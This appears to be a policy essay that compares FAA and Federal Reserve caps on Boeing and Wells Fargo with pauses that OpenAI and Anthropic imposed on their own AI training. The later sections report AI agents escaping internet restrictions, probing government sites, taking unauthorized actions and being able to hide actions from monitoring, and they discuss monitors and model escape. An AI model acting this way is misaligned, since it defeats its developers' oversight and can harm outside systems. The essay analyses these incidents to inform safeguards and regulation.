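On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four key bolts were missing. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded similar planes the next day. On 24 January it let them fly again after inspections, but capped production of the MAX family at 38 planes a month. Boeing had faced no formal limit on MAX output before, according to FTN News' *Boeing raises 737 Max output to 47 aircraft a month*.

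The FAA also made Boeing write a plan to improve quality and track measures such as hours of rework and parts shortages. It then raised the cap in steps. In October 2025 it allowed 42 planes a month after inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). In May 2026 it allowed 47. Boeing had tested its system at that rate before the final review, according to AviationPros' *FAA approves Boeing's next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says*. Boeing wants to reach 52 next and later 63, if regulators agree.

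Raising a cap in steps is safer than removing it all at once, because each increase shows whether the new controls work at a slightly higher limit. It also rewards the company every few months instead of only at the end. Wells Fargo could finish most of the work and still get no relief from its cap.

The cap had little direct effect on output for more than a year. Boeing slowed its own production line after the accident, a strike stopped it for several weeks in the autumn of 2024, and output did not reach 38 planes a month until around the middle of 2025. After that, the limit started to cost Boeing money. Shepardson and Catchpole explained that planemakers receive most of a customer's payment on delivery, and that Boeing was deep in debt. Four more planes a month would bring in about $2.4 billion a year, assuming a discounted price of roughly $50 million each. In September 2025, the FAA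 also proposed fines of $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the accident, which is about a sixteenth of the assumed price of one plane.

The federal investigation blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing, according to Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production*. Investigators also faulted the FAA, whose audits had failed to catch the problems. So the FAA had to improve its own work while judging Boeing's recovery. An AI agency would face this problem from the start, because it would be judging companies' controls before it had much experience of what good ones look like.

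Reports differ on how much of the limit remains. AirInsight's *737 MAX* (2026), from a trade site, describes the FAA as having lifted the cap by March 2026, moved to oversight based on Boeing's performance, and begun handing some certification of individual planes back to Boeing's representatives. The later reports of a final review in May, and of targets that still need regulators' agreement, suggest that Boeing cannot choose its own rate. Accidents like the one in 2024 are so rare that a couple of years without another would not show that the planes had become safer.

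### The threat behind the advice

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the theory behind this approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which arranges a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, where most cases should end. The levels above it are, in order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts near the bottom, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and moves back down when the company cooperates.

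Mild supervision works better with a severe sanction behind it because the company knows what may follow if it ignores the advice. Suppose supervisors tell a developer to rebuild its test environment at a cost of $20 million. If the worst they can do is impose a $1 million fine, the developer saves money by refusing, even if the fine is certain. If they can impose a cap that would cost it $400 million, rebuilding is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a cap is above 5%. Most companies would then rebuild, and supervisors would seldom need the cap.

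A company's managers know that a regulator whose only sanction is closure will rarely use it, because closing the company would also punish customers and staff. Sanctions in the middle of the pyramid make the threat believable. Wells Fargo's cap was painful enough to matter, but customers could keep using the bank while it was in force.

American AI rules offer few measures between the mild and the severe. New York's fines are trivial for a large developer, while the June order against Anthropic cut off everyone's access to two models. A temporary limit on the size of training runs, or a ban on one kind of test, would fill some of the gap.

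The enforcement pyramid depends on the regulator having time to climb it, and Silicon Valley Bank failed while supervisors were still near the bottom. With AI, a model could escape during the weeks a regulator lost by beginning every case with a friendly letter. Gradual escalation is therefore a poor response to immediate danger, and the FAA didn't try it in 2024. It grounded the planes first and used the production cap for the slower work of changing how Boeing built them.

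Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in the bargaining, to guard against regulatory capture. For AI, such a group would need staff who could understand technical evidence and keep it secret, but it could object if an agency was about to lift a limit too early.

### Pauses that companies impose on themselves

OpenAI slowed model development in August 2026 because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It said it would first train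 and test models on a smaller scale, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI introduced a more precise rule for individual alerts. If a monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This reverses the choice that staff made on 27 June. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, staff carry it out. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

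At first Anthropic appeared to take a different view. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 1 September the public learned that Anthropic had paused some training too, stopping higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after incidents disclosed in July (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The August statement must have come during the pause or soon after it. The statement and the pause are compatible, since Anthropic may have needed the time to put the safeguards in place, but outsiders could not have known that.

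OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It also said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

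OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, by its own count 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI deserves credit for setting a demanding test of its own defences, but it also chose the test and decided that it had passed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

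The outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research had published their own findings the day before. In a pilot review earlier that year, they had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks later, to improve its security and the model's alignment. The delay did not follow an accident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety and security. The Straits Times reported that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security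 issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Dario Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use about half its lead, though it expects its smaller experiments to recover some of the time. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though many things move a share price in a day. Wells Fargo's shares fell about 9% on the first trading day after its cap, when the wider market also fell sharply.

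### Who holds the key

The limits on Wells Fargo and Boeing stayed until a regulator agreed to change them, so every month of delay cost each company money and gave it a reason to produce better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves when their limits end, and they can redefine the test for lifting them if it proves harder than they expected.

OpenAI is trying to make its decisions more formal. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to thezvi, its guidelines give approval power to the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management did not hold all the vetoes. This would help, because a research lead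 is a poor judge of whether to approve their own project.

The board's role is still loosely defined. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, but says only that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the foundation's safety committee. A binding version would require the committee to approve the restart.

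Embedded evaluators could provide something like Wells Fargo's third-party review. Apollo Research, one of the groups now working inside OpenAI, has a team of six there for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether safeguards would detect them if they did. But thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Like other embedded evaluators, however, it cannot keep a training run on hold.

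Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, wants predictable and verifiable pacing across all the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions, Nolan reported. Amodei has asked for laws that would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a limit would also end when conduct improves, but it would be triggered by a model's capabilities rather than by a scandal or an accident.

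If an incident triggers a cap, developers have a reason to hide incidents or stop looking for them. OpenAI and Anthropic might have searched their records for escapes less thoroughly this year if each discovery could have stopped their training. A law could reduce this problem by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself, or by limiting a company only when it fails to fix a problem it has reported. Triggering the cap at a capability threshold instead avoids this problem, though developers could still game the tests.

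While Wells Fargo was barred from growing, other banks could make the loans it could not, and borrowers were probably no worse off. A cap on one AI developer could let a less careful rival overtake it, so a law should apply the same conditions for imposing and lifting a cap to every frontier developer, even if only one is capped at a given time.

### Which measure for which risk

The choice of measure depends on whether inspectors can count the activity, how quickly it could cause harm, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the activity would move elsewhere. The table applies these questions to five risks at AI developers. The entries are judgements, and better measuring tools could change them.

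| Risk | Can inspectors measure the activity? | How fast and reversible is the harm? | Can the activity move? | Measure that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large training runs | Yes, from chips and electricity | Possibly fast, and perhaps irreversible | Partly, to smaller runs or other countries | Compute cap, raised in steps after outside checks |
| Tests of hacking ability | Partly, from network records | Hours or days, often repairable so far | Not easily, since the test needs the developer's model | Fixed isolation rules, plus an immediate power to stop tests |
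| New models building their successors | Partly, from logs of internal use | Faster with each generation, and hard to reverse | Yes, to older models or to rivals | Waiting period, with outside inspection of the logs |
| Misuse of a released model | Yes, while the developer runs it, but not once the weights are public | Varies widely, and nobody can recall public weights | Yes, to rival or open-weight models | Testing before release, plus a power to withdraw |
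| Ignored warnings and pressure to meet deadlines | Hardly at all from outside | Slow to build up, and correctable if someone notices early | No, the habits stay with the company | Supervision of decisions, with a cap if the company does not improve |

Boeing's output is well suited to a cap because inspectors can count planes and Boeing cannot easily build 737s anywhere else. Training runs are almost as well suited, although a developer can replace some computing power with better methods. Officials cannot cap the pressure to meet deadlines. The most they can do is limit something else the company wants, as the Federal Reserve did when it capped Wells Fargo's assets because of how the bank treated its customers.

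A conditional limit is a poor first response to fast or irreversible harm because it usually begins after something has gone wrong. An escaped model may do its worst damage before anyone investigates. For those risks, the limit has to be in place beforehand, and the company should have to prove that its controls work before it may start the activity. OpenAI's proposed safety documentation would work this way if someone outside OpenAI could reject it.
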